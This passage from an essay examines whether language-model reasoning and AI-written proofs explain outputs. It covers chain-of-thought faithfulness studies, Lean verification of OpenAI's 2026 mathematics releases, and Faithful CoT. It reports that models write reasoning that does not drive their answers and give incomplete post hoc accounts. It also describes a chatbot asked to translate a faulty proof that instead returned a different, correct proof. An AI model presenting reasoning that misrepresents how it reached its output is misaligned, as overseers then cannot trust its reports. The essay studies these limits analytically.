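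In an early study of this kind, *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning*, researchers at Anthropic found that larger and more capable models wrote less faithful reasoning on most tasks. They concluded that such reasoning can be faithful if one chooses the model's size and the task carefully. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors into the written steps, and links the steps' effect on the answer to the task's difficulty. This makes sense, because a model can store intermediate results in the text, but doesn't need to if it can find the answer in a single pass.

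### Proofs that a computer has checked

A fluent proof may be invalid even in mathematics, which should suit written chains best because a theorem follows from stated premises alone. In early 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten new research problems as a test called First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, AI systems confidently wrote proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI tried the problems with an internal model, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

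A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, can do this checking. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. The author must mark any gap with the keyword "sorry", so gaps are easy to find. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs contained no "sorry".

A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. Within a day it withdrew three because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*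 (2026).

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that lack a Lean proof. Independent review is slow, but journals have accepted proofs by another company's system, AxiomProver, each paired with a Lean version, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

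If Lean accepts a proof without gaps or extra axioms, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, barring a bug in Lean. This is true whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. But someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean's subtraction for the numbers 0, 1, 2, … stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. A theorem about differences can therefore mean something unintended if its author chose the wrong kind of number.

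### The checked proof may be a different proof

Even when the formal statement is right, a successful check doesn't establish that the proof written in English is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. This factorisation is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 but the product is −1. The chatbot returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it.

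The chatbot can revise its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the formal proof proves the theorem. So if the original argument is wrong, the chatbot can succeed only by replacing it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's claimed proof, published in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code use different arguments to reach different bounds on a quantity involving the pressure.

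Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem has been proved, but anyone who wants to rely on the written argument still has to check it.

### Why did the model write this proof?

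A checked proof can also fail to explain the theorem. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean version of such a solution could remove all doubt about the theorem without helping him see why it holds, much like the 1,482 cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem.

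The proof doesn't explain why the language model produced it rather than another, because its premises are axioms and definitions, and none of them is about a language model. With the October manuscripts, OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families of results (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). It did not publish the prompts (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). The model is also unreleased, so outsiders lack nearly all the premises of the forward calculation.

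OpenAI supplied an account of how the proofs of the ten August results came about. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) points out that a language model wrote this account, reconstructing it from reasoning that OpenAI hasn't published. Hint experiments give us reason to doubt that such post hoc explanations are complete.

Here we can deduce that the theorem is true, but not why the model wrote this proof. This differs from the loan example, where we could deduce the model's output but not whether the loan would be repaid.

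### Letting the derivation make the decision

A developer can make sure that a valid derivation also produces the output by having the language model translate the question and another program derive the answer. In Faithful CoT, a method Young describes, the language model turns the question into a short program, and running that program gives the answer. The method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can write as a program.

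A bank could divide the work much as in the biopsy example. The language model would list the facts in the applicant's letters, and a solver would derive a verdict from those facts and the bank's written policy. That verdict would be the bank's decision, so the derivation would faithfully explain how the decision followed from the listed facts. It wouldn't explain why the language model took the applicant's contract to be permanent.
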